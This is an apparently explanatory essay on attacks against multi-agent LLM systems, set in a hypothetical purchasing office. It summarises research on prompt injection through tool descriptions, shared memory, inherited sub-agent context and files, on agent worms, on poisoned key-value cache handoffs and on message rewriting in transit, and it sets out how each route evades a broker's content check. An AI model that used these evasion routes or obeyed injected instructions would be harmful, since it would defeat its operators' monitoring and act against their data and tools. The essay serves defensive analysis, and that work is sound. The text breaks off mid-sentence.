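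| Carrier | Example | Does it pass through the broker? |
|---|---|---|
| Message between agents | The research agent's reply to the coordinator | Yes |
| Tool result | The supplier's web page, as the research agent receives it | No, the broker gets only what the research agent writes about it |
| Tool description | The text that tells the writing agent what its email tool does | No, software loads it when the agent starts |
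| Shared memory | Notes about suppliers that all four agents can search | No, unless the company routes reads and writes through the broker |
| File | A template for comparison emails on machine 2 | No |
| Inherited context | A conversation copied into a helper that the coordinator creates | No |
| Internal model state | Numbers that one model computed while reading and hands to another | Possibly, but a content check for text can't read them |

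The company could install the same check in more places, as ChannelGuard does for tool output and shared memory. But someone has to notice a carrier before it can be checked, and some are easy to miss.

An attack can be carried in a tool's description. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* discusses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Under this protocol, the model often reads tool descriptions before it uses any tool, so a misleading description can change which tool the agent picks. Checking tool results would come too late to prevent that choice.

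Shared memory is a problem because its contents last. Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) point out in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* that organisations often share a memory store across sessions, users and services, so an attacker who writes to it once can influence many later tasks. If a false note about a supplier gets into the purchasing office's store, any agent that searches for that supplier may find it. Deleting the note later doesn't reverse what the agents have already done or remove copies they have made elsewhere.

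### What a new agent inherits

Many frameworks (the software that runs agents) let one agent create another. If the coordinator starts a helper to check the invoices, the framework may copy the coordinator's whole conversation into the helper. This happens inside machine 2 without any agent sending a message, so the broker has nothing to check.

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) models this formally. Its agents form a tree with the main agent at the root. Each agent *a* has a memory *m*(*a*), which includes its conversation. When *a* creates a child *b*, *b* may receive all of *m*(*a*), a selected part of it, or nothing. An attack places a malicious item ε in one agent's memory.

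If the framework copies all of the parent's memory to the child, then *m*(*b*) = *m*(*a*), and the child inherits any injected instruction ε. The same is true when *b* creates children of its own, so a single injection into the main agent reaches every agent created below it afterwards. A child that starts with a short prompt written for one task receives ε only if the parent passes on the part containing it. A model may still ignore an instruction it has inherited.

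Cleaning up is also difficult in this model because the child receives a copy of the parent's memory as it stood at time *t*₀. If the company finds ε and removes it from the parent at a later time *t*₁, the child still has the old copy and may act on it. Likewise, a user who withdraws an instruction after *t*₀ has told only the parent. The purchasing office would have to find and restart every helper that the coordinator had created since the injection arrived.

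Cai and colleagues tested these ideas on OpenClaw with near-default settings. They gave the main agent a rule to read out a shared file whenever a user's message contained a certain word. They then had it create a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. After changing the file, they sent the sub-agent the word, and it read out the new contents. This shows that the sub-agent had inherited the rule and wasn't repeating an old answer. They conclude that inheritance is "live", but a copied rule would have produced the same result, and their own model represents the sub-agent's memory as a copy.

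In another test, the main agent recorded that a shared file was safe, and the record stayed in place after a second agent changed the file. In a third, a user told a sub-agent to shut down another sub-agent's task, and it did so even though it had no authority over that task.

Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, and all five were susceptible. They reported no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the framework permits the attacks but not how often a given model would comply. The worst case may also be rarer in OpenClaw than the paper's model suggests. According to the paper, OpenClaw's default settings don't give sub-agents the tool for creating further agents, which would normally limit the spread to the sub-agents that the main agent creates itself.

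Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role, so sub-agents inherit less. Cai and colleagues attribute this mostly to the frameworks having fewer features. Nothing enforces this limit, and a later version could let sub-agents inherit more.

Cai and colleagues propose labelling each part of a parent's memory and passing on only the parts that the child's role permits. Before acting, children would also have to check a shared log for anything the parent has withdrawn. The authors argue from their model that these measures would have stopped the attacks, but they didn't measure the effect. The first measure depends on accurate labels, which they leave to future work. Even with accurate labels, a helper that compares prices would need the supplier summary, so it would also receive any instruction hidden there.

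### Instructions that wait in files

Files let an instruction outlast the conversation in which it arrived. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied text that spreads from agent to agent in this way. They describe the attack as three events in order:

*W*(*f*) → *R*(*f*) → *A*

First, an agent writes attacker-influenced text to a file. Later, the framework or an agent loads the file back into a model's input, and the model then takes a risky action, such as changing its configuration or messaging another agent. Days may pass between the writing and the loading, and the attacker doesn't need to be present for the loading. Some frameworks automatically load certain files on a schedule to check for waiting work.

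Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for files of this kind. It found 31 in three open-source frameworks, whose names they are withholding while the maintainers work on fixes. Five go into the system prompt, and the other 26 go into the part of the input that normally holds the user's requests. The models complied more often with text from the second group, but the paper describes compliance only as "high" and "lower", without giving numbers.

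The researchers then sent one message from an unprivileged test account in a closed environment. With no further human action, the text spread along a chain of three agents in each framework and along a chain that crossed from one framework to another. In a separate comparison of two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both complied 100% of the time. The paper doesn't report the number of attempts, and both are small models from 2024 and 2025.

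In these tests the agents infected each other through shared chat channels, so a check on those channels might have blocked the spread, but it would have missed the writing and reloading of the file. A permissions test on one framework suggests what would have happened. When the researchers disabled messaging, the text stopped spreading but stayed in the first agent's files. Disabling file writing instead stopped it from persisting but not from spreading. Only a minimal set of permissions stopped both, and it also stopped the agents from doing their normal work.

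Their defence, RTW-A, tries to break the sequence while leaving most permissions in place. The framework labels any file that an outsider may have influenced, and blocks it from being loaded into a model that can still take risky actions. Agents can't change the files that define their identity and policies. Notes for long-term memory go into a separate store, and only short, structured entries that meet fixed rules move from there into trusted memory. A model that has just read outside material loses its risky permissions until it starts afresh, a person approves the action, or a program outside the model validates the material.

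RTW-A blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated on the one framework where they tried it. They also prove that it prevents the sequence above from completing. The proof assumes complete mediation, meaning the framework controls every load of a file into a model and every risky action. An agent with unrestricted disk access would break this assumption, and Zha and Wang say that such systems need additional controls in the operating system or container.

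The paper also reports that normal work continued undisturbed, but gives no measurements of tasks completed or time lost. Those measurements would be useful because the paper's list of risky actions includes sending a message to another agent. In the purchasing office, the research agent reads web pages from strangers and then reports to the coordinator. Under RTW-A, each report would need approval or validation, and for free text a person would probably have to do it.

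### Passing internal state instead of text

Agents can also communicate without writing anything. When a language model reads a text, it computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at each layer. It stores them in a key-value cache, which it uses to produce its answer. If one agent passes its cache to another, the second agent can skip reading the text, which saves time and money.

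Commercial systems already move caches between machines that run the same model. Passing them between different models is newer and requires a mapper, a program that converts one model's cache into a form the other can use. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes that papers on this kind of communication have mostly studied cooperation and efficiency. Security research on it has begun. *LCGuard* (2026), for example, treats a shared cache as a channel between agents, while earlier work treated it as part of the infrastructure for running models.

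*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well defences against prompt injection work when one model reads untrusted material for another. The main agent ran on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. It followed 0.4% of the injected instructions when it read the benchmark's material itself. When a smaller model read the material and passed on a converted cache, the rate rose to about 30% with each of four standard mappers, and to 44.2% with another version. The main agent had been trained to handle text that it reads itself, but in these tests the smaller model read the text.

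An injection in text may also fool the research agent into writing a bad summary. But the broker can inspect that summary on its way to the coordinator, which then reads it with its own defences working. With a cache, neither has any words to examine. Signing the cache wouldn't help, because the instruction was already in the web page.

The proposed guard corrects the converted cache before the main agent uses it. In tests with an attacker who controlled the first model, the guard brought the success rate of harmful requests to within 4.5 percentage points of the rate without any handoff. These tests measured whether the model refuses harmful requests, not whether it resists injected instructions. An attacker who retrained the first model to get around the guard still succeeded, though this took considerable resources.

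In the experiment by Baser and colleagues, the malicious text was on a page that someone could have checked. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed that text in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*. They first ran a four-agent system on the same questions with and without an attack in the text, and kept the cases where the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one. They estimated a direction *d* from the difference between the two sets of caches. They then ran the system on clean text and replaced a cache *z* with *z* + α*d*, where α sets the strength of the change.

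Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 87% to between 3% and 20%, depending on which handoff was altered. On a multiple-choice science test, it fell from 91% to 0% at one handoff. Random guessing would score higher, so the change seems to have pushed answers towards wrong options rather than just making them random. These are the strongest results from a search over settings on a small open model, and simpler ways of estimating *d* reduced accuracy less.

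This attacker needs access to the caches, for instance through a compromised server, so it is usually a machine attacker. This doesn't matter yet for the purchasing office, whose agents exchange text. It would matter if the company adopted cache sharing to cut its bills and kept relying on the broker's content check.

### Messages that are harmless one at a time

Even if everything passes through the broker, some harm is not visible in any single message. Deng and colleagues cite work in which tools that look harmless separately form a dangerous chain. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* recommends judging the whole sequence of calls, arguments and results.

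Suppose the company keeps last year's price secret from suppliers but lets the database agent answer yes-or-no questions about whether an offer is competitive. The answer to "Is 40 euros below what we paid?" reveals little. But each answer can halve the range of possible prices, so ten answers can single out one price among 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the broker checks each message separately, it must either pass all ten or block a question that staff have good reason to ask.

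Spending limits have the same weakness. A rule that sends orders above 5,000 euros to a manager does not catch three orders of 2,000 euros each. The broker can keep a running total for each supplier, but it must then identify which messages belong together, and an attacker can spread the orders over several weeks, agents or supplier names. Running totals work best when the company can specify in advance what to add up, as it can with money. Measuring how much a series of answers has revealed is much harder.

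### Information in timing and length

An attack may also not depend on the content of messages. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can use someone else's program without it passing the customer's data to the program's owner. This is the confinement problem. Lampson observed that a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike a program doing its job badly, which produces wrong answers.

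Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel through which data can escape. Storage channels use something that the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill, with extra information encoded in them. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on the load of the computer. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes timing channels as covert channels that convey information through when something happens.

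Both of the last two kinds exist between agents. A reply whose length depends on a confidential figure is a legitimate channel that also reveals something about that figure. The revealing delays that Tallam and Miller warn about are a covert channel, and the broker could approve every word of a reply without affecting them. The eavesdropper in *Whisper Leak* also used the size and timing of packets, although nobody was trying to send information through them.

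Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. A customer who can tolerate some leakage can instead limit how much information the known channels carry. The purchasing office can therefore claim to restrict what agents write to each other, but it shouldn't claim that a hijacked agent has no way to signal to another.

### How much does a partial check stop?

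Suppose a content check stops 95% of the attacks that pass through it, and that the routes it covers carry 60% of all attacks. The share that it stops overall is

0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, or 57%.

Of all attacks, 43% get through: 3% that the check examined and missed, and 40% that it never examined. A perfect check on the same routes would raise the share of attacks stopped from 57% to only 60%, while extending the existing check to routes that carry 80% of attacks would raise it to 76%. A company in this position should usually look for uncovered routes before paying for a better detector.

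An attack counts as covered if any step it needs passes through the check. The self-spreading text above needed a message to reach the next agent, so a check on messages covers its spread but not the damage the text does to the first agent.

Even 57% is optimistic, because the 60% describes where attacks went in the past, perhaps before the company installed the check. Attackers who learn about the check will use another route if they can, and the check won't stop those attacks. The 95% is also likely to fall as attackers adapt.

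The check may still have been worth installing, since the other routes may be harder to use. For example, without any defence, an attack by message might work 80% of the time and an attack through a shared file 20% of the time. If the check cuts the first figure to 4%, the attacker will switch to the file. The attacker's best chance of success has then fallen from 80% to 20%, though testing only messages would give a figure of 4%.

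An attacker who can only edit the supplier's web page doesn't have this choice and has to go through the research agent. From there, the text can reach the writing agent through the broker or through something both agents can read. If the company removes the research agent's access to shared notes and files, only the broker's route is left. The company can also restrict the email tool to a fixed list of addresses. As long as the writing agent has no other way to send data out, this restriction applies to every carrier in the table, because an email to an outsider has to go through that tool however the instruction reached the agent.

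## Why are network attacks often left out, and when is that safe?

People who design internet protocols normally assume that the network is hostile and that the computers at each end have not been compromised. Rescorla and Korver's "internet threat model" gives almost complete control of the connection to an attacker, who can read any packet, remove or change it without detection, and send forged packets that seem to come from a trusted machine. The model leaves out compromised computers because it is extremely hard to protect a protocol against them.

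The Dolev–Yao model, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983, formalises the same attacker for use in proofs. The attacker carries every message between the honest parties and keeps a set *K* of everything they have seen. They can open an encrypted message in *K* if the key is also in *K*, build new messages out of anything in *K*, and send the results to anyone. They can't guess keys or tamper with encrypted text. Suppose the research agent sends {price = 40}ₖ, the price encrypted under a key *k* that the attacker lacks. The attacker can't read or change it, but it is now in *K*, so they can deliver it again tomorrow. A proof in this model has to show that the protocol would reject the second copy.

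Messages in the Dolev–Yao model have no size or timing, so a proof in the model can't rule out leaks through either. The model also doesn't cover whether the recipient should believe a message, so a protocol proven secure in it could still deliver an injected instruction intact.

Many papers on attacks between agents reverse these assumptions. They assume that the network delivers messages as sent and that agents go wrong because of what they read. The threat model of *PropGuard* (2026), a defence that follows an attack as it spreads through a system, covers prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool attacks, which all reach an agent through its inputs. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) attack through prompts, web pages and the descriptions that agents publish of themselves. Paul and Nandy's attacker and the ones in *TAMAS* start from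 similar positions. In 2025, He and colleagues complained that earlier attack papers also left out network attacks.

Surveys tend to cover a wider range of attacks. Ferrag and colleagues make protocol vulnerabilities one of their four categories, and *SoK* includes an attacker who controls shared infrastructure, such as the router or the coordinator. So the omission seems common in papers that build and test attacks, and less common in papers that catalogue them, though this selection is too small to estimate a percentage.

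### Seven attacks on the connection

The table covers the connection between machine 1 and machine 2. In mutually authenticated TLS, each side proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that links a name to a public key.

| Attack | Content check | Signature with message number | Mutually authenticated TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | No | No | Hides the text, but not its size or timing |
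| Replay | No | Yes | Yes, on that connection |
| Insertion of a forged message | Only if the text looks suspicious | Yes, if the receiver rejects unsigned messages | Yes |
| Modification | Only if the new text looks suspicious | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion | No | Shows a gap once a later message arrives | Shows that data is missing, but can't restore it |
| Delay | No | Only if the message also has a signed time | No |
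| Flooding | No, and each check adds to the cost | Helps to discard forgeries cheaply | Helps to turn strangers away |

An eavesdropper can read a signed message as easily as an unsigned one, so only encryption helps.

A replay works even if the attacker can't read the message, and a content check would pass the copy because every word is genuine. TLS numbers the pieces of data on each connection and rejects copies. But TLS 1.3 has an optional feature called early data, which lets a returning client send a request before the connection is fully set up. TLS doesn't by itself prevent replays of that request, so the purchasing office shouldn't use early data for orders.

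Cryptography helps most against insertion and modification. In one of Rescorla and Korver's examples, an attacker waits for a customer to order something and then changes the delivery address, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a card number. Orders normally contain addresses, so a content check would find nothing to flag. A signature check or TLS would detect the change.

Deletion is harder to detect. If the research agent reports 14 euros by mistake and then sends a correction, an attacker who drops the correction leaves the coordinator with the wrong price. The coordinator can detect the gap in the message numbers only when the research agent sends another message, which may be after the email has gone out.

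An attacker can also delay a message. A manager's approval might arrive after the price has changed but still have a valid signature and an unused message number. To reject it, the receiver needs a signed timestamp and a limit on how old an approval can be.

Flooding means sending more messages than the receiver can handle. All three defences do some work on each message, so the broker should reject unsigned messages first, then run the content check, and call a model last.

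### Protecting the message or the connection

Rescorla and Korver's distinction between protecting a message and protecting a connection matters most at the broker. The research agent's TLS connection ends there, so without a signature the coordinator can tell only that the broker delivered the message. This matters little if the company runs the broker itself, but it matters more if the company rents one from a provider. When the research agent sends "40 euros", the provider's software decrypts the message, reads it and encrypts it again for the coordinator. If someone at the provider changes 40 to 14 before the message is encrypted again, neither connection detects the change, even though both are working as designed.

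*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap. Gateways and brokers often have a legitimate reason to end the TLS connection, and whoever controls them can then read and rewrite the text. A signature that the research agent creates and the coordinator checks would reveal the change. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes combining mutually authenticated TLS on each connection with a signed envelope that stays on the message from sender to recipient.

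This arrangement conflicts with content checks in the broker. If the research agent encrypts its message so that only the coordinator can open it, the broker can't read the message to check it. If the agent signs the message without that extra encryption, the broker can read it but can't edit it without invalidating the signature. ChannelGuard, for example, shortens suspicious messages to two sentences, so they would no longer match the sender's signature. The broker could instead block suspicious messages, or pass on the original with its own signed warning. The company could also move the content check to the coordinator's end, after the signature check.

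Signing each message separately doesn't protect the conversation as a whole. In the purchasing office, one signed message might be "order 100 units" and the next "cancel that order". A dishonest relay can deliver the first and drop the second, and the signature on the delivered message will still be valid. Rescorla and Korver make a similar point about web pages, which a browser assembles from many separate transfers.

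Lun and colleagues offer an alternative to signatures in which the sender transmits a message over several routes and the receiver takes a vote. With five routes, three carry the whole message and a short fingerprint of it, and two carry only the fingerprint. The receiver accepts the message if at least three of the five fingerprints agree. Computing the fingerprint requires no secret, so a malicious route can alter the text and attach a matching fingerprint, but the honest routes will outvote it.

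In tests by Lun and colleagues, attacks never succeeded when the attacker held one or two of the five routes and always succeeded with three or more. As they acknowledge, this follows from the voting rule, so the tests mainly confirm that the program works. Security depends on whether the routes are really independent. Five routes through one provider all fail together. Splitting them two, two and one among three providers prevents any single provider from holding a majority. All the routes in the experiments shared one backend, so the effect of independent routes remains untested.

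Signatures work even if every route is hostile, as long as the sender's key stays secret. Lun and colleagues avoid signatures because someone has to issue, store and replace the keys inside agent frameworks, which are prone to leaking information. That may be a real obstacle in a large system with many owners, although Lun and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches in experiments. For a purchasing office with four agents, managing four keys is surely easier than renting brokers from three companies.

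### Rewriting messages in transit

He et al. call their attack on intercepted messages "agent-in-the-middle". Before each new attempt, the attacker's language model evaluates how close the previous attempt came to succeeding and writes an instruction suited to the victim agent's role. The attacker knows the system's task but not which models the agents use or how they are connected.

The researchers gave the attacker two goals. One was to make the system produce a specific wrong result, either a multiple-choice answer shifted by four letters or a program with a harmful extra function. The other was to make the system refuse to answer. They tried four layouts: a chain, a tree, a complete network in which every agent is connected to every other, and random connections. The table gives some of the success rates with agents built in AutoGen, one of the two frameworks they tested.

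| Goal and task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, biology questions | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Harmful function, programming (HumanEval) | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refusal, biology questions | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refusal, programming (HumanEval) | 86.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 84.9% |

(Results for the other framework, Camel, are harder to use, because the paper's tables swap some of its figures for the tree and the complete network.)

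In a chain, no other agent can challenge the victim. In the other layouts, the remaining agents can notice an odd answer and object, but an extra function in a working program attracts less attention. The victim's place in the speaking order also matters. In the complete network, the rate of wrong biology answers was 43.9% when the attacker intercepted messages to the second agent to speak, and 95.3% when it intercepted messages to the last.

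He and colleagues also attacked two systems that write software. The attack worked at least 75% of the time on MetaGPT, which works as a chain, wherever they intercepted messages. It never worked on ChatDev when they intercepted messages to the "chief executive" or "chief product officer", probably because ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase. It worked 45% to 69% of the time when they targeted ChatDev's chief technology officer and programmer, who take part in writing the code.

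These results come from agents that ran on GPT-4o, which is now dated, but a somewhat newer model doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lun and colleagues rebuilt the attack from its description and ran it on MetaGPT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Without a defence, it succeeded on 90% of tasks in one programming test and 100% in another, though they caution that the absolute rates depend on their reconstruction.

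He and colleagues justify their attacker by citing known eavesdropping techniques. But eavesdropping only lets an attacker read messages, and this attack has to rewrite them. An eavesdropper can't do that if TLS runs from one agent's machine to the other's. Lun and colleagues' dishonest gateway is a more convincing version of the same attacker, because someone who controls a relay can rewrite messages. Neither paper measures how hard it is to get into that position.

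An intermediary who rewrites messages is both a network attacker and a source of prompt injection. The change happens in transit, so a signature stops it. But the attack succeeds only if the new text persuades a model. When He et al. made the attacker's messages more persuasive, the success rate in the complete network rose from 13.6% to 43.9%. If a paper covers prompt injection but excludes "network attacks", readers can't tell whether it covers this attack.

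A content check can help here too, but it takes much more computation than a signature. Lun and colleagues had a language model judge the messages in AutoGen and Camel, and the attack success rate dropped to 0.4% or less. But on Camel, the judge blocked between 10% and 44% of harmless outputs, depending on the task. In the MetaGPT test, the judge used 35 times as many tokens as the system did without it. It makes sense to use signatures for changes in transit and keep the content check for bad text that an honest agent has signed.

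### Are the reasons for leaving the network out good ones?

Network attacks are often left out partly because standard protections already exist. If machines 1 and 2 use mutually authenticated TLS, testing whether an attacker can change 40 to 14 in transit would teach us nothing new. This is a good reason when TLS covers the whole path and the software won't work without it. Some programs start with an unencrypted connection and then negotiate a secure one, and Rescorla and Korver warn that an attacker may be able to force the connection to stay unencrypted. They also think a protocol's specification should state which protections a secure lower layer must provide, not just that the protocol should run over one. For example, a company can check whether "the broker accepts only encrypted connections from these four certificates", but "we use TLS" is too vague to check.

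Another reason is that a different team manages the network. This works if that team knows what the agents depend on. If it installs a gateway that decrypts traffic between the two machines to inspect it, the agents will keep working as before, and the people who wrote their threat model may never hear about the change. Rescorla and Korver note that an application often can't tell what protection a virtual private network (VPN) has given it.

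They also advise against assuming that an internal network is safe. Protocols designed for closed networks often end up being used on the internet, someone may reconfigure the network and open it to outsiders, and some of the most serious attackers are insiders who already have access.

Experimenters have a better reason, since mixing layers makes results hard to interpret. Peters-Gill and colleagues used only genuine messages to show how a planted instruction became a trusted request between two CaMeL agents. Adding an interceptor would only have made it unclear what caused the leak. Paul and Nandy's result for signatures is hard to interpret because it isn't clear whether they tested a hijacked agent or someone forging messages on the channel. Leaving the network out of an experiment is fine if the conclusion is equally narrow. The measured attack success rate then applies to one kind of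 attacker, and a company can't use it to estimate the rate for a deployed system that faces others.

Budzyn and colleagues point out that many multi-agent systems run as a single program, which makes some network protections redundant. The coordinator and the database agent, for instance, exchange messages inside machine 2. But if the company rents its language models from a cloud provider, the coordinator's software still sends the text of each incoming message to the model over the internet.

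### Servers that don't check who is calling

In most uses of TLS, only the server proves its identity. The client usually identifies itself separately with a bearer token, a secret string that works for anyone who presents it. Budzyn and colleagues warn that attackers can steal and replay these tokens, and recommend that both agents authenticate. They say this is necessary to stop man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone poses as each party to the other.

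Rescorla and Korver explain that authenticating one side is enough to keep an attacker out of the middle of a connection between two honest parties. But the attacker can still open a new connection and pretend to be the side that didn't have to authenticate. That is acceptable for an online shop, which serves strangers anyway and checks their payment separately, but not for the writing agent, because anyone who reaches it could tell it to send an email.

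*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* reports that agent systems often identify agents by the conversation and their described roles, which an attacker can imitate with one sentence. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, explain that agents from different organisations often have no shared authority to vouch for their identities, which makes impersonation and interception easier. Someone who excludes network attacks because TLS handles them should be able to name the authority that issues the certificates.

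The main protocols leave much of this to the people who deploy them. The 2025 versions of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, require encrypted web connections in production and instruct servers to authenticate every request. However, each server chooses its own authentication method, such as mutual TLS, and declares it in its "agent card", a public description of the agent. Signatures on agent cards are optional.

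The 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) make authorisation optional. A server that supports it over the web should follow a scheme based on OAuth, a common standard for access tokens, and the services that issue the tokens must use encrypted connections. A tool that runs as a local program gets its credentials from the environment it runs in. Neither protocol required signatures on individual messages in those versions. Both have changed several times since launch, so a company should check which version it runs. It should also check its settings, because software can comply with either protocol without using the optional protections.

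Identity also matters when agents look for partners. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes an agent that asks which other agents can summarise email. An attacker forges the reply to bring a malicious agent into the system. Authentication would stop the forgery, but attackers can also get their agents chosen without forging anything. Qiao and colleagues gave two models a set of agent cards and asked them to pick an agent for 106 flight bookings. When two cards differed in tone, the models picked the more positive one about 98% of the time. A signature on the card wouldn't help, since a malicious agent can sign its own flattering description.

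### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides what a message says but not how long it is. With the ciphers that TLS normally uses, as McDonald and Bar Or explain,

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant.

Many services send a model's answer one token at a time, so an eavesdropper can see a series of packet sizes that follows the lengths of the tokens. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work by Weiss and colleagues that used such a series to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. It also cites AgentPrint, a system that identified which agent had produced the traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 (missed cases and false alarms both lower the score, and 1 is perfect). The eavesdropper needs access to the network path and classifiers trained for each agent and provider, and gets only a probable answer.

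In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) applied traffic analysis to teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, contract analysis and fixing software bugs. The eavesdropper saw only the sizes, timing and direction of encrypted packets between the agents and their model, and none of the messages between agents. A classifier identified the kind of task up to 90.7% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The tasks were still detectable from a single agent's traffic.

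The test conditions favoured the attacker. Every recording belonged to one of the ten kinds of task, and the classifier had seen labelled examples of each. The eavesdropper also knew where each job began and ended. The researchers recorded the traffic inside their own server, so it had none of the irregular delays of a real network. The paper also gives the number of usable runs as 2,838 in one place and 3,970 in another. An outsider watching the purchasing office's traffic would have a harder time, but might still find out that the company was negotiating a contract and not just looking up invoices.

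McDonald and Bar Or tested adding random padding to the data, sending several tokens at once, and mixing in extra packets. Each defence made their attack less effective, but none stopped it. They shared their findings with model providers and worked with them on initial countermeasures. Pouryousef and colleagues got their later results from open models running on their own machines, so those results don't show whether the countermeasures work.

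Agents have an advantage over people here because the coordinator's software can wait for a complete reply, while a person likes to see the answer appear word by word. If the research agent sends its reply in one piece, padded to a standard size, the eavesdropper learns little beyond when it replied. The company can do this on its own connections, but for traffic to a rented model it depends on what the provider offers.

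A threat model can reasonably assume that TLS hides message text. If a company also needs to keep competitors from learning what its agents are working on, the threat model has to cover traffic analysis separately.

### When messages stop arriving

TLS can't stop an attacker from breaking a connection. Rescorla and Korver describe how an attacker can forge a packet that makes one side close the connection, despite the encryption. They argue that defending against denial of service is still worthwhile, even though nobody can stop all of it. They advise dealing with the attacks that do the most damage relative to what it takes to stop them, and making attackers do more work than their victims.

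Agents are at a disadvantage on that last point because a one-line message costs almost nothing to send and can set off a long series of paid model calls. Budzyn and colleagues call this a "denial-of-wallet" attack and suggest a spending limit for each job, though too tight a limit will also stop legitimate work. Mutual TLS lets the receiving machine reject unknown senders before any model sees the message, but a hijacked agent has a valid certificate, so the company needs the spending limit as well.

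An outage can also disable other defences. Suppose the company moves its content check to a separate machine, and the broker passes messages on unchecked whenever that machine doesn't answer. An attacker can then switch off the check by blocking that one connection, without reading or forging anything. If the broker holds the messages back instead, the attacker can only stop the work. Lun and colleagues made the safer choice in their voting scheme. The receiver needs a majority of all five routes, not just of those that reply, so an attacker can't win the vote by blocking the honest routes.

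## Why are attackers with access to the machine left out?

Like protocol designers, the makers of much ordinary software leave out machine attackers. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. An attacker who runs code under a user's account can change anything that the account can change.
2. The defence and its secret keys are among those things.
3. A mechanism can guarantee nothing against someone who can rewrite it.

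If all three are true, the defence can't guarantee anything against this attacker. Suppose the broker runs on machine 2 under the same account as the writing agent. Someone with access to that account can edit the broker to accept every signature. A stronger signature scheme wouldn't help, because the attacker has changed the program that checks the signatures.

The argument is valid, but whether an attacker on the machine can reach the defence and its keys depends on how a company sets up its system. Even a defence that guarantees nothing on a captured machine may still slow the attacker down, leave evidence of tampering, or protect other machines.

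### What browser makers exclude

The *Chrome Security FAQ*, published by Chromium, the open-source project on which Google's Chrome browser is built, responds to reports that someone can compromise Chrome by planting a malicious file where the browser will load it, or by changing the device's settings. It says that no application can defend itself against someone who has logged in as the user or can run software with the user's privileges, because that person can alter the browser's program files, change its settings and read all the user's data. The developers treat an infected machine the same way because, although the attacker may be far away, their code can do anything the user can do.

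Microsoft Edge's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* makes a similar argument. People often report that they can read the passwords Edge has saved on their own computer. Edge encrypts these passwords on the disk but has to decrypt them to use them. On Windows, a program can insert code into another program running at the same or a lower privilege level, so malware can collect the passwords as Edge loads them. The Edge team describes the encryption as a deterrent and not "a hard security boundary". It excludes these attacks only until it has stronger protections.

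Both teams still consider some attacks that take place on the user's computer. If an attacker can use Chrome's updater to gain more privileges than they started with, Chromium's developers may treat that as a vulnerability. The Microsoft Edge team describes a case in which the browser temporarily saved an installer in the user's Downloads folder. A website could make the browser download a malicious file with the right name to the same folder, and the installer might then load it. Planting a file in a protected program folder is out of scope, because the attacker must already control the machine. In this case the attacker started with only a website, so the team counted Edge's use of the Downloads folder as a bug.

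The boundary also depends on what the developers control. On most systems, Chromium's developers don't treat a local user's bypass of a company's browser policies as a security bug. On ChromeOS, Google's own operating system, they may treat it as one, because the browser is more closely integrated with the system and can enforce policies more strongly.

Leaving out attackers with access to the machine can also weaken a defence against attackers on the network. A computer keeps a list of authorities whose certificates it accepts, and a company or an antivirus program can add its own. Whoever controls the added authority can decrypt and change web traffic while Chrome still shows the connection as secure. Chrome's developers accept this because anyone who can add an authority could also change Chrome itself. In the purchasing office, TLS protection for traffic between the two machines likewise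 depends on nobody having tampered with either machine's list.

The browser makers' argument fits a single computer better than a system of agents. An intruder with the user's account already has most of what the browser protects, so there is little left to defend. In the system of agents, though, an intruder on machine 1 doesn't yet have the invoices or the email tool on machine 2.

### Programs that run on other people's computers

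Researchers faced a harder version of this problem in the 1990s with "mobile agents", programs that could stop running on one computer, move to another with their data, and continue there. For example, a shopping agent might visit several sellers' computers to compare prices. In *Mobile Agent Security*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Jansen and Karygiannis (1999) examined how a host computer could attack an agent running on it, which is often called the malicious host problem.

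The host runs the agent's instructions, so it can observe all of them, along with any unencrypted data the agent carries. A seller hosting the agent could learn its negotiating strategy, delay it, or change "sell" to "buy" in its messages. Jansen and Karygiannis concluded that an agent can't prevent its host from tampering with it, but may be able to detect the tampering.

One of the techniques they describe uses a new secret key for each visit. Suppose the agent's owner gives it a key *k*₁ and keeps a copy. At the first shop, the agent records the price *r*₁ and computes a checksum *c*₁ = MAC(*k*₁, *r*₁), which nobody can produce without the key. It then computes the next key as

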